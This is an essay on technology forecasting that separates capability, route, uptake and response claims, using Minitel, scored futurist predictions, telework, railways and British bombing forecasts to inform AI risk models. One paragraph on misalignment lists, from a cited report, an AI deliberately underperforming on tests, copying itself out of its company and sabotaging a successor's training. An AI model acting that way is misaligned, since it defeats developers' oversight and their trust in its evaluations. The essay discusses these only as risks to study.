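# Forecasts that got a technology right and its use wrong, and what they mean for AI risk models

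## The four claims inside a technology forecast

Technology forecasting predicts what machines, materials and techniques will be able to do, when they will arrive and how far they will spread. It grew into an organised discipline after the Second World War, largely because the United States government wanted to know which new technologies would matter to its armed forces. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) defined it as predicting the "invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of something useful. This definition leaves out what people do with a technology once they have it and how others respond, although a forecast of harm depends on both.

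Forecasters have often correctly predicted what a technology would do but misjudged its consequences. That record matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers and governments now base safety policy on forecasts of harm, and much of the evidence for those forecasts comes from tests of capability, meaning what an AI system can do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks, and treats test scores as one input to a risk estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 specialists, adds that an analyst who leaves out attackers, targets and defences can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

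Suppose someone forecasts that within five years AI will let criminal gangs shut down hospital computer systems at will. This forecast contains four claims. The *capability* claim is that some AI system will be able to find and exploit the weaknesses in hospital software. The *route* claim is that gangs will get hold of that system in a form that works for them and use it against hospitals. More generally, route covers who obtains a capability, in what form, and what they use it for. The *uptake* claim is about how fast and how widely the technology comes into use, such as whether one gang tries it once or two hundred gangs try it every week. The *response* claim is that hospitals, software makers and the police will not have found a way to stop most of the attacks. Route, uptake and response together make up the *mechanism*, which is everything between a capability and its effects.

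### Minitel

The French Minitel network is a case involving little harm in which some of the four claims proved right and others wrong. In 1978 two senior civil servants, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, told President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing that joining computers to telecommunications would change society as radically as the industrial revolution had. The state telephone administration, the Direction générale des télécommunications (DGT), built a national network and lent subscribers small terminals, called Minitels, for free. The first service was an electronic telephone directory, meant to replace the paper one. The DGT argued that savings on printing would help pay for the terminals, according to *The Era of Fragmentation, Part 3* (2020), a history of early online services. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *From Information to Communication*, thinks the directory was an "excuse" to get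 a huge number of terminals into homes, so that a market in information services would follow.

The capability claim was correct. *France's Experience with the Minitel* (OECD, 1998) reports that by 1989 the directory covered 24 million telephone subscribers and thousands of people could search it at once.

Uptake is harder to score. The DGT had 120,000 terminals in service in 1983 and 5.6 million in 1990. Britain had launched a similar system, Prestel, three years before the French, but it signed up only 76,000 subscribers in its first five years. Feenberg stresses that the French used no technology that the other countries lacked. The difference was that Prestel's customers had to buy an expensive decoder for their television sets, and outside firms could not at first connect their own computers to the system. Hart (1988), in *The Teletel/Minitel System in France*, attributes the French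 success mainly to the free loan of terminals. Someone who knew only what the equipment could do could not have predicted that uptake would differ between France and Britain. Yet even in France, planners had expected every telephone subscriber to have a Minitel eventually, and OECD figures show that 17 percent of homes had one in 1991.

The route surprised nearly everybody. The planners expected households to consult databases, and their early official documents hardly mention messages between users. In 1982 hackers turned the technical-support facility of the information service Grétel into a place to chat. Its operators resisted feebly, then adopted the invention and made a fortune. Imitators followed, many of them offering sexual conversation under pseudonyms. In the summer of 1985 the data network behind the system collapsed under the traffic, cutting off banks and government agencies.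 Feenberg blames users skipping from one chat service to another, while Hart blames people who redialled repeatedly when they could not reach the leisure services.

Minitel's telephone directory had the most users, while chat took a very large share of consumers' hours and, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* (2017), earned the most money. The common claim that the French got a directory and used it for chat is therefore true by some measures and not by others. In the figures Feenberg cites, messaging took up 40 percent of the hours of domestic traffic by 1987, and the OECD puts the "personals" at close to half of consumer use that year. In the OECD's 1988 breakdown, which includes business traffic and the directory, personals come to 19 percent, the directory to 18 and business services to 27. And 85 percent of Minitel users had looked something up in the directory during the previous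 month. Hart's figures for the mid-1980s are odder, with banking and finance at about 40 percent of traffic and news at 20, but most of his data came from a sales presentation, and the DGT subsidiary that marketed Minitel abroad had collected them. People did use the directory as planned, but chat, which the planners had barely considered, drove the network's growth for some years.

Responses to the system shaped the outcome both early and late. Newspaper publishers feared for their advertising revenue and fought the project from the start. They won after the change of government in 1981. The telephone administration could offer only the directory, and private firms with a publisher's licence would supply the rest. Would-be operators without a licence printed fake newspapers to qualify, so the system's opponents helped make the chat services possible. Later there was a backlash against chat.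 Companies blocked the main consumer number from their office terminals, monthly calls to it fell from 70.6 million in January to 52 million in November, and the government introduced a code of conduct and new tariffs. Excluding the directory, personals fell from 34.6 percent of consumers' time online in 1988 to 26.9 percent in 1992, but still led every other consumer service.

### The arithmetic of one route and of two

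For a single route, the four claims form a chain of probabilities:

P(harm) = P(capability) × P(route given capability) × P(uptake given both) × P(harm despite the response)

The last factor, also conditional, is the chance that harm follows once the capability exists, the expected people have it and they use it on the expected scale. Multiplying illustrative values of 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the four factors gives 2.7 percent, so a forecaster who is 90 percent sure of the capability can still have good reason to think the harm unlikely.

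Others divide the chain differently. In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a version, reproduced by Touzet and colleagues, with three factors: the capability exists, somebody misuses it, and harm follows from the misuse. The last two include uptake and response without separating them, so it is hard to see afterwards which of them the forecaster got wrong. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses quantities instead of yes-or-no questions: how many attackers there are, how often each one attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. This suits recurring harms, for which the useful answer is an amount per year.

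The chain is exact only if each factor takes account of the ones before it. In practice, analysts often use numbers they estimated separately. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified; a model with ten parameters has forty-five pairs that might be related. The problem is most serious for response. An estimate of how well defences work, taken from a period when few people used a tool, may be much too low once many do, because heavy use alerts the defenders. The estimate can also be too high, because attackers learn. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing campaign (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords) whose operators learn from their first hundred failures. Anyone who assumes the next attempt has the same odds as the earlier ones will underestimate the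 chance of an eventual breach.

The estimate so far covers only one route to harm. Suppose an unlisted route has a 0.10 chance, across all its steps, of leading to harm given the capability. The listed route's chance, given the capability, is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03. If the two are independent given the capability, the chance that at least one leads to harm is 1 − (0.97 × 0.90) = 0.127. Multiplying by the 0.9 for the capability gives about 0.114, more than four times the original estimate. Omitting the second route changes the estimate far more than assuming independence does, since the total would be 0.09 if the listed route led to harm only when the other did, and 0.117 if the two never led to harm together.

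An error about the mechanism can also make the estimate too high. If hospitals respond well enough to lower the last factor from 0.2 to 0.02, the single-route figure drops to 0.0027, even though the capability forecast is no less accurate.

One mistake is to treat proof of capability as proof of harm. A convincing laboratory demonstration raises the first factor only from 0.9 to 1, and the single-route estimate from 0.027 to 0.03. Another mistake is to treat the failure of one expected route as proof of safety. Removing the gangs' route lowers the two-route total by about a fifth, from 0.114 to 0.09, but an analyst who had listed only that route would think the risk had fallen from 0.027 to zero.

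Both inferences are sometimes useful. If the capability had started with a probability of only 0.05, the same demonstration would have raised the estimate twentyfold. The failure of one route can also be good evidence against another when both rely on the same difficult step. Old forecasts and trials of AI both provide evidence on how often people go wrong in these two ways.

### Four terms from the study of AI risk

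A *threat model* is an account of how a particular harm would come about, step by step. *Threat Models (AI)*, an entry on an AI safety discussion site, uses the term in this broad sense. It cites the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who wants a threat model to explain how people come to build a very powerful AI system and how that system then leads to catastrophe. Touzet and colleagues reserve the term for cases that usually involve an adversary who intends harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids the term because it suggests an attacker, and some AI risks have no clear attacker. The broad sense is more useful for comparing forecasts because it includes accidents and slow changes as well as attacks.

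*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other tools they have, so measuring it always requires a baseline. Barrett and colleagues use attackers with little or no help from AI as theirs. They distinguish a higher chance of success per attack from a larger number of attacks and from the ability to target richer or better-defended victims. Jackson and colleagues expect such baselines to become scarce as AI becomes part of ordinary operations. Uplift describes ability, so even a large uplift causes no harm if the people who have it never attempt the task.

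*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists possible forms, including a system that deliberately does badly on tests to hide what it can do, one that tries to copy itself out of the company, and one that sabotages the training of its successor. The developer gives such a system its access and its work, so no criminal needs to obtain anything for harm to occur.

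That is why *internal deployment* matters, meaning a developer's use of an AI system inside the company, before or without public release. Anthropic used an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model internally from February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing the model on April 7. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before the public saw it. Delaney and colleagues point out that systems at this stage often have access to training infrastructure and security controls, while few outsiders can examine the systems. For a harm that starts there, the relevant measure of uptake is how much of its own work a single company has handed over to AI, rather than how many people outside use it.

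### What counts as "capability right, mechanism wrong"

A forecast belongs in this class if its author predicted a capability that arrived roughly as described and roughly on time, and also predicted a route, an extent of uptake or a response that turned out materially different. A forecaster who wrote only that people would one day consult computers from home does not qualify, because they did not say how and so cannot have got that wrong. A forecast is also excluded if the capability came decades late, because the capability prediction itself failed, whatever happened afterwards.

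Minitel is a case where the forecast was wrong about route, and also about uptake if we count the DGT's hope of a terminal for every subscriber as a forecast. The result depends heavily on whose forecast we score. Nora and Minc wrongly expected France to become a leading exporter of terminals, while an official who expected only that people would look up telephone numbers on a screen was right.

Some forecasts fail because people act on them. A warning of attacks on hospitals may lead hospitals to repair their software, which prevents the attacks. The forecast was wrong about the response, but it may have done a great deal of good. The National Research Council therefore judges a forecast by whether it helped people make better decisions, and concedes that nobody can tell this, or whether the forecast was accurate, until afterwards.

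Judging forecasts after the fact introduces bias. Writers retell the story of Minitel because its outcome was surprising, while a forecast that came true in every respect makes a less interesting story. Feenberg notes that once a technology has settled into its final form, the result looks inevitable and people forget that it could have turned out differently. In the first Minitel trial, at Vélizy, a channel meant for comments to the project team soon became a general space for discussion. The planners therefore had evidence of how people would use the system, but it is easy to pick that sign out now from all the others they had. A famous case like this one can show that a forecast may be right on some of the four claims and wrong on others. Measuring how often that happens requires a list of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out, and then scored one by one.

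## Surveys of past technology forecasts

The best-known list of technology forecasts to be scored later is in *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned forecaster, and Anthony Wiener. They listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast independently on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 one that had not come true yet but might, a 4 one that was wrong, and a 5 one that made the judge wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

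Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected far more. They wrote that some responsible opinion considered each innovation very likely, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser (2017), who reviewed Albright's results for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to happen. A more generous reading is that they thought 90 to 95 of them each had a "great likelihood" of happening, perhaps 65 to 90 percent. Even then, they should have expected about 60 successes. Muehlhauser prefers the harsher reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, on which the two would have bet at odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1. Those odds correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 percent, so the innovations on the main list, being more likely, must have had probabilities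 above 83 percent.

The Brier score gives a sense of how bad this record is. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave each of 100 events a 90 percent chance and saw 45 happen would score 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45, compared with 0.25 for giving every event a 50 percent chance.

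Accuracy differed widely between fields. When Albright sorted the forecasts into nine groups, about 80 percent of those about computers and communication were correct, and no other group did better than 50 percent. Albright's explanation is that the underlying technologies kept improving and getting cheaper for decades, and that each fall in cost let more people experiment with them. Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, though they could not explain why from their data. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, suspect that the same pattern holds for military sensing and information processing.

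*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) gives some evidence that a capability's own history is the best guide to its next advance. The study compared two statistical models on 2,393 predictions covering 2005 to 2023. One used four measures of how the capability had advanced so far, and the other added twenty indicators describing the products on sale. In most years, the added indicators made the model worse at ranking likely advances above unlikely ones. They also made its more confident predictions overconfident. So there is some reason to trust capability forecasts in computing more than in most fields. The study did not test whether knowing how a capability has advanced helps predict who will buy it.

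### The best and worst forecasts, sorted by claim

Muehlhauser reproduces the four forecasts that Albright's panel rated highest and the four it rated lowest. The table sorts them by the claims set out earlier: capability, route, uptake and response.

| Forecast for the year 2000 | Panel's rating | Main claims | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, worldwide and local | Among the best | Capability, at a low price | The capability arrived and prices fell |
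| Pervasive business use of computers | Among the best | Uptake | Businesses adopted them |
| Direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers | Among the best | Capability and route | Both claims held |
| Many applications for lasers | Among the best | Capability and route | Many of the listed uses arrived |
| Human hibernation for hours or days | Among the worst | Capability | Capability failed |
| Human hibernation for months or years | Among the worst | Capability | Capability failed |
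| Nuclear explosives for excavation, mining, power and research | Among the worst | Route and uptake | Tests moved earth, but uptake failed |
| Cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence | Among the worst | Capability against an opponent | Capability and response are hard to separate |

Hibernation is the simplest case because nobody learned how to do it, so the question of who would use it never came up. Nuclear explosives, by contrast, could dig. The United States had already tested the idea in 1962 by blasting a crater nearly 400 metres wide in the Nevada desert, and the Soviet Union went on to run a larger programme. But the explosions also spread radioactive fallout, and neither country made them a normal way of building canals or mines. Even this is not purely a case of getting the capability right and the use wrong, since the same forecast also covered power generation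 and other uses that had their own technical problems.

Missile defence is harder to classify because "reasonably effective" depends on what the attacker does. An interceptor that reliably hits one missile on a test range may fail against fifty missiles and many decoys. Forecasts of a weapon's capability therefore often include unstated assumptions about how an opponent will respond.

The forecast about business computers, however, shows that forecasters can get uptake right. Businesses already had computers in 1967, so this was almost entirely a prediction about uptake, and the panel put it among the best on the list.

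Because these eight forecasts come from the two ends of a ranking, they cannot show what proportion of forecasts were of each kind. Forecasts of things that became possible but that people chose not to use probably rank nearer the middle, since Albright's scale had no grade for them. The economist John Kay reviewed Kahn and Wiener's list in 1998 and found one such forecast, automated grocery and department stores, which he called technically feasible but unwanted. A judge could reasonably have graded it 3, because it might still happen, or 4.

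### Three science-fiction writers and a list of futurists

Kahn and Wiener were professionals with a reputation for boldness. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict the future when they haven't been selected for being right. While he was co-head of Open Philanthropy, he asked the research firm Arb Research to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because all three were famous for entertaining fiction rather than accurate nonfiction. Arb excluded the fiction and gathered 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. It searched these for predictions by pattern matching and by hand, then worked with contractors to score them. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

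Among predictions reaching at least 30 years ahead, Asimov had 23 right, 29 wrong and 14 ambiguous. Clarke had 129 right, 148 wrong and 48 ambiguous, and Heinlein had 19 right, 41 wrong and 7 ambiguous. Excluding the ambiguous ones, Asimov got 44 percent right, Clarke 47 percent and Heinlein 32 percent. Arb also graded each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something generally known at the time, to 5, for something no existing trend suggested. Of the predictions graded 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24, and Heinlein 1 of 17.

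Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, judges the forecasting records of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein to be not great but not terrible. Karnofsky's view is slightly more favorable. He is impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, but he thinks Heinlein's record is bad. He also observes that interesting predictions often come true 40 to 50 percent of the time, whoever makes them. (The annual State of AI Report scores its own one-year forecasts at 48 percent.) Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but thinks they could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. He argues that people should take AI forecasts seriously even if they are only as good as Asimov's, and that they may well be better because much more work goes into them.

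Dan Luu, a programmer and essayist, looked at professional futurists instead and found much worse results. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid picking only successful ones, and found a poor record for everyone whose predictions were old enough to check. The physicist Michio Kaku was right 3 percent of the time, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7 percent and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, made predictions that were mostly too vague to score. Luu thinks the weak predictors applied a few big ideas to every subject, knew little about the details and rarely examined their past mistakes. People with deep knowledge of a field did better, such as the engineer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his predictions right.

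Luu picked the better predictors from memory, though, and concedes that this could bias the comparison. An older study with a broader sample, Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), gives less reason to rely on expertise. Wise compared predictions by Americans with what had happened since, and found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the subject of the prediction.

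Scores for Kurzweil's predictions depend heavily on the scorer. An admiring article credited him with 86 percent, counting 127 of 147 predictions as correct or nearly so. Luu checked the list that the article cited and arrived at 7 percent. Karnofsky mentions two other assessments, of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. In these, predictions about 2009 were right about as often as wrong, while predictions about 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as right. Differences between the lists account for some of the spread, but the scores of 86 and 7 percent are for much the same predictions.

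Many of the failed forecasts Luu describes were wrong about what technology would be able to do, which also counts against the simple view that futurists foresee machines correctly and misjudge people. In 2001, Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. The designer Buckminster Fuller thought people would travel by radio.

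### Capabilities compared with effects

In a short post called *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser suggests that educated opinion at any given time greatly underestimates what will become technically feasible. In his view, futurists judge feasibility much better but expect things too soon. Like everyone else, they show little ability to predict a technology's long-term social consequences or which feasible inventions will sell. He describes these views as impressions from reading old predictions and histories of invention, and says a systematic survey would be welcome but expensive.

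Wise found that predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technological change. Fewer than half of all the predictions had been fulfilled or were on their way to it. Arb's data show the same pattern. Arb separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky reports the totals and the technology-only figures, and subtracting the second from the first gives the figures for the interaction predictions.

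| Author | Technology only: right / wrong | Share right | Economy or culture: right / wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 / 4 | 73% | 12 / 25 | 32% |
| Clarke | 85 / 82 | 51% | 44 / 66 | 40% |
| Heinlein | 14 / 20 | 41% | 5 / 21 | 19% |
| All three | 110 / 106 | 51% | 61 / 112 | 35% |

All three writers did better on predictions about technology alone. Counting every ambiguous prediction as wrong still leaves a gap, at 42 percent against 31 percent. The evidence is modest, however, because Clarke made 277 of the 389 predictions that Arb could resolve, and his gap is only 11 points. Predictions about society may also have been bolder or more loosely worded. The success rate on capability was only 51 percent, which is far from reliable.

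The lists support the part of Muehlhauser's impression about timing, at least for Kurzweil, whose predictions for 2019 did worse than those for 2009. They cannot show whether futurists judged feasibility better than educated people of the time did, because nobody asked those people to rate the same predictions.

We also can't tell from these percentages how often a forecaster gets the capability right and the mechanism wrong, because Arb scored separate statements rather than both claims in the same forecast. Suppose every forecast had contained one claim of each kind, and that capability claims came true 51 percent of the time and effect claims 35 percent, the rates Arb found. If an effect can't come about without the predicted capability, then every forecast with a correct effect also has a correct capability, and 16 percent of forecasts have the capability right and the effect wrong. If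 no forecast got both right, the figure would be 51 percent. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two.

The low end of that range assumes that effects depend on the capability the forecaster had in mind, but sometimes another technology produces them. In 1982 a group of American forecasters predicted that by 1998 many homes would use videotex, the type of service that included Minitel, for messages, information and shopping. Videotex was never widely adopted in the United States, but the Pew Research Center points out that the list of uses is a fair description of what people later did on the internet. About a quarter of Americans were online in 1998.

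A comment on Muehlhauser's post discusses the many predictions about what airships would do to warfare and travel. The commenter thinks nearly all were wrong because the outcome depended on details such as the strength of the frame and the drag of the wind. Airships did fly, so the capability forecast looks correct, but they could not fly well enough for most of the proposed uses. When a forecast does not say how good the technology has to be, a shortfall in performance can look like a mistake about uptake.

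### Telework, shopping and horses

Forecasts about travel show how people inferred the wrong effect from a correct prediction of a technology's capability. In 1971 the Dutch transport ministry predicted that picture telephones would be in fairly general use around 2000, that businesses would hold meetings by video, and that people would have less reason to travel. *Tasten naar de toekomst* (De Wilde, 1999) pairs this forecast with computer scientist Jan Everink's 1983 sketch of everyday life around 2000. In Everink's sketch, an ordinary citizen finishes work, probably near home, and probably cycles back through much lighter car traffic.

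The same ministry later paid for research into why such forecasts go wrong. Geels and Smit (1997), in *De invloed van de informatiemaatschappij op verkeer en vervoer*, collected old expectations of how computers and telecommunications would affect traffic, and compared them with what happened. Their article *Failed technology futures* (2000) identifies seven features that point to pitfalls in such expectations. Lyons, Farag and Haddad, in *The Substitution of Communications for Travel?*, explain two of Geels and Smit's arguments that apply well to telework and shopping.

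One argument concerns functional thinking, in which the forecaster reduces an activity to a single purpose and asks whether a machine could serve it. People go shopping to see other people as well as to obtain goods, but a forecaster who considers only the goods would predict that ordering from home will end the trips. The other argument is that forecasters ask which existing activities will move onto the network and overlook how new means of communication change what people do. For example, someone who meets a client or a friend online may later travel to see them.

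De Wilde gives a Dutch example of the same mistake. The motoring club ANWB encouraged its members to take mobile phones on holiday, so that relatives could reach them directly and its emergency call centres would have less work. Holidaymakers found it so easy to ring the centres that they called more often, sometimes to ask about the next day's weather.

Lyons and colleagues assemble British figures showing that telework grew without the expected effect on traffic. Between 1997 and 2005, the share of workers who were based at home and needed a telephone and a computer to work there rose from 3 to 7 percent. The average worker's commuting journeys fell from 374 a year around 1990 to 321 in 2002–03, and official statisticians thought telework was part of the reason. But between 1996 and 2004, the distance travelled per person rose by 3 percent, even though trips per person fell by 5 percent.

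The travel saved by commuting less often can be lost in several ways. A person at home may make a separate trip for an errand that used to fit into the drive to work, or someone else in the household may take the car. People who commute less often can also live further from work. Someone who drives 20 miles each way five days a week covers 200 miles, but if they move to a house 35 miles from the office and go in three days a week, they cover 210.

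Odlyzko, in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, thinks forecasters have made this error for about two centuries. Supporters and opponents of the early railways both expected trains to replace horses. Instead the number of horses grew, and in Britain it did not peak until 1905. Trains were fast and cheap, but goods and passengers still needed horses to get to the station. The economy grew with the railways, so there was more to carry, and railway companies also used horses to move wagons around their yards.

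Suppose that horses do 60 units of long-distance haulage and 40 units of local work, and that railways take over all the long-distance haulage. If cheap rail transport triples local carting, horses now do 120 units of work, up from 100. Demand for horses rises whenever local carting grows to more than two and a half times its original level. A forecaster who knew everything about locomotives could not have said whether the number of horses would rise or fall without also knowing how much freight would grow. The capability and uptake of railways were clear enough by then. Forecasters misjudged the response, meaning what people would do once long-distance transport became cheap.

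Odlyzko concludes that communication and transport always grow together, and that forecasts of less traffic thanks to telecommuting are almost certainly wrong. Lyons and colleagues are more careful. They quote the transport researcher Patricia Mokhtarian, who also found that the two had historically grown together, but they note that travel in Britain had grown much more slowly than the economy since 1992, and they leave open how much telecommunications contributed to this. Their figures end in 2005, long before the 2020 pandemic led far more office workers to work from home. The old telework forecasts would score better on uptake today than in 2000, but they might not score better on traffic.

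In 1995 the astrophysicist Clifford Stoll dismissed online shopping, partly because he thought customers wanted to touch the goods and nothing could replace browsing and talking to salespeople. Amazon opened its online bookshop that July, as Quartz recounts. Geels and Smit also stress the social side of shopping, but they use it to explain why online buying need not replace trips to the shops, whereas Stoll used it to predict that people would not buy online at all. The fact that an activity has a social purpose is not enough to predict how many people will give it up.

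In *Lessons and pitfalls from failed technology futures* (2000), Geels and Smit also observe that sweeping early promises help a technology along, because images of the future guide firms' strategies, government investment and what users buy. They regard the shift from grand promises to sober assessments as a normal part of technological development. This complicates any scoring of forecasts, since some that score badly may have been quite effective at promoting the technology.

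### What the scores leave out

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reviews the main studies that scored past forecasts, including those by Albright, by Fye and colleagues, and by Kott and Perconti, and finds serious limitations in all of them. Open Philanthropy then commissioned a new study, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which aimed to check at least 400 long-term forecasts and test which methods and subjects were associated with accuracy. Open Philanthropy also found this study's results difficult to learn from.

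Vague wording makes some forecasts hard to judge. Albright's judges mostly agreed about direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers but disagreed about "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". One of Clarke's successes in Arb's data is his 1964 prediction that in perhaps fifty years a person could conduct business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. Karnofsky assumes that Clarke meant a business call. If so, Clarke predicted a capability and was right. If Clarke meant that working from Bali would put a business at no disadvantage, the verdict is much less clear.

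The share of forecasts counted as correct also depends on the pass mark. Kott and Perconti judged 81 percent of the military forecasts they assessed at least partly correct. If a valid forecast needs an accuracy of 0.5 or more, 66 of the 81 forecasts qualify, but if it must score above 0.5, only 59 do, or 73 percent. In Spicer, *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, an AI model re-scored one of Asimov's articles on Arb's scale and gave the same mark as Arb on 7 of the 10 predictions that both had found.

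The surveys also usually lack a baseline for how likely each prediction seemed when it was made. Muehlhauser points out that if someone had polled experts in 1967 on how likely each of Kahn and Wiener's innovations was, the results would have shown which successes were surprising. Suppose one forecaster makes ten predictions that informed people already consider 90 percent likely, and nine come true. Another makes ten that they consider 10 percent likely, and three come true. The second has a lower hit rate but is much more worth listening to. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100 percent in Luu's survey mainly by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who had made bad ones. Arb's difficulty grades were an attempt at a baseline, but the people who assigned them already knew what had happened.

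Most lists also give a single mark to a statement that contains several claims. "Pervasive business use of computers" is mostly about uptake and "human hibernation" is about capability, but each counts as one of a hundred forecasts. Arb's categories come closest to separating capability from uptake, but they still group route, uptake and response together.

Finally, a list of predictions contains only what the forecasters thought of. One reader of Muehlhauser's post considers this the worst failing of futurism and says futurists missed home computers, the web and antibiotics. In the earlier example of attacks on hospitals, most of the risk came from the second route, which no judge could have marked wrong because nobody had listed it. Finding such omissions requires comparing what people prepared for with what happened, which is possible only where they left plans and budgets as well as predictions.

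## British forecasts of city bombing, 1924 to 1945

Between the two world wars, British officials planned for an enemy who would bomb London from the first day of the next war. *Problems of Social Policy* (Titmuss, 1950), the official history of Britain's wartime social services, compares their estimates and preparations with what happened. Bombers did come in large numbers and for years, but in the whole war they killed about a tenth as many people as one official estimate had predicted for the first two months. The expected mass panic never happened, and hardly anyone had planned for the most widespread serious harm.

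### The multiplier of fifty

In 1924 the Air Staff, the Royal Air Force's senior planners, needed to estimate how many people each ton of bombs would kill or injure. Their main evidence came from the First World War. *The Expected Attack*, Titmuss's opening chapter, reports that Germany dropped about 300 tons of bombs on the British Isles in that war and caused 4,820 casualties, or 16 a ton. The rate was much higher in the aeroplane raids on London in 1917 and 1918, at 121 casualties a ton in the two daylight raids and 52 a ton in the sixteen night raids. The Air Staff thought it "fair to assume" fifty casualties a ton in densely populated areas, a third of them deaths.

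Titmuss explains in *The Expected Consequences* that this sample was tiny and contained errors. The Air Staff divided the 1,088 casualties of the night raids by 21 tons of bombs, but the official history of the air war put the weight at about 24.5 tons. The casualties also included 130 people hit by anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt in a rush for a shelter. Excluding these people and using the larger tonnage gives a rate of 930 ÷ 24.5, or about 38 casualties a ton. A single disaster at a printing works accounted for another 123 casualties.

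Even an accurate estimate of casualties per ton of bombs would not have stayed constant. As people die, go to hospital or leave the city, each later ton falls among fewer people. In the first five months of 1941, the rate in the London region ranged from 2.9 casualties per ton where there were fewer than five people per acre to about 20 where there were more than forty.

The expected tonnage of bombs kept rising. In 1924 the planners expected 100 tons on London in the first 24 hours and 50 tons a day from the third day on. By 1934 the Air Staff's maximum was 150 tons a day, and by 1937 it was 644, with perhaps 3,500 on the first day. Each time, officials multiplied the tonnage by fifty to estimate casualties. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where that multiplier came from. The Ministry of Health could not dispute the Air Staff's figures, so it accepted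 them and worked out what they would mean for hospitals.

New evidence at first made the estimate worse. The Home Office adopted a rate of 72 casualties a ton, based on reports that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona in March 1938. About six months later it received figures for almost the whole Spanish war, in which 730 tons had fallen on Barcelona and caused 17.2 casualties a ton. That rate was very close to what British cities would soon experience, but Titmuss could not tell from the files whether the officials who needed the new figure ever saw it.

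Some officials doubted the forecasts. When the Ministry of Health took over hospital planning in 1938, it inherited calculations that between 1 million and 2.8 million beds would be needed. Its new hospital division asked whether any country could go on fighting with casualties on that scale. According to *Preparations*, Titmuss's chapter on the emergency medical service, the division did not tell other departments about these doubts and did not feel competent to dispute the figures with the Air Ministry.

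### Forecast against outcome

The table compares some of the main forecasts with the outcomes, most of which come from Titmuss's chapter *Arithmetic of Stress*.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | Close to 10,000 tons in a fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Heaviest 24 hours on London | 3,500 tons | 1,184 tons, by Germany's own claim |
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in night raids |
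| Civilians killed | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Civilians injured | 1.2 million in sixty days | About 235,000 in the whole war |

The sixty-day figures come from a 1937 estimate by the Committee of Imperial Defence, which was considering compensation for the victims. At fifty casualties a ton, 1.8 million casualties imply 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day, close to the Air Staff's 644. Over the whole war, about 71,000 metric tons fell on the United Kingdom and caused 295,000 casualties. That is nearly twice the implied tonnage but about a sixth of the predicted casualties. The actual rate was 4.2 casualties a ton, which makes the multiplier of fifty look twelve times too high.

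This is unfair to the Air Staff, because the multiplier was meant for crowded areas and many of those bombs fell on small towns and open country. Large cities had 15 to 20 casualties a ton, so the multiplier was about three times too high for them.

The bombing was also spread over five and a half years. Airminded's *The expected holocaust*, a post on a historian's blog about air warfare, plots the predicted attack against the actual monthly casualties. In that comparison, the predicted attack is about 100 times as intense as the worst month of the Blitz, the German bombing campaign of September 1940 to May 1941, but only about ten times as destructive as all the wartime bombing combined.

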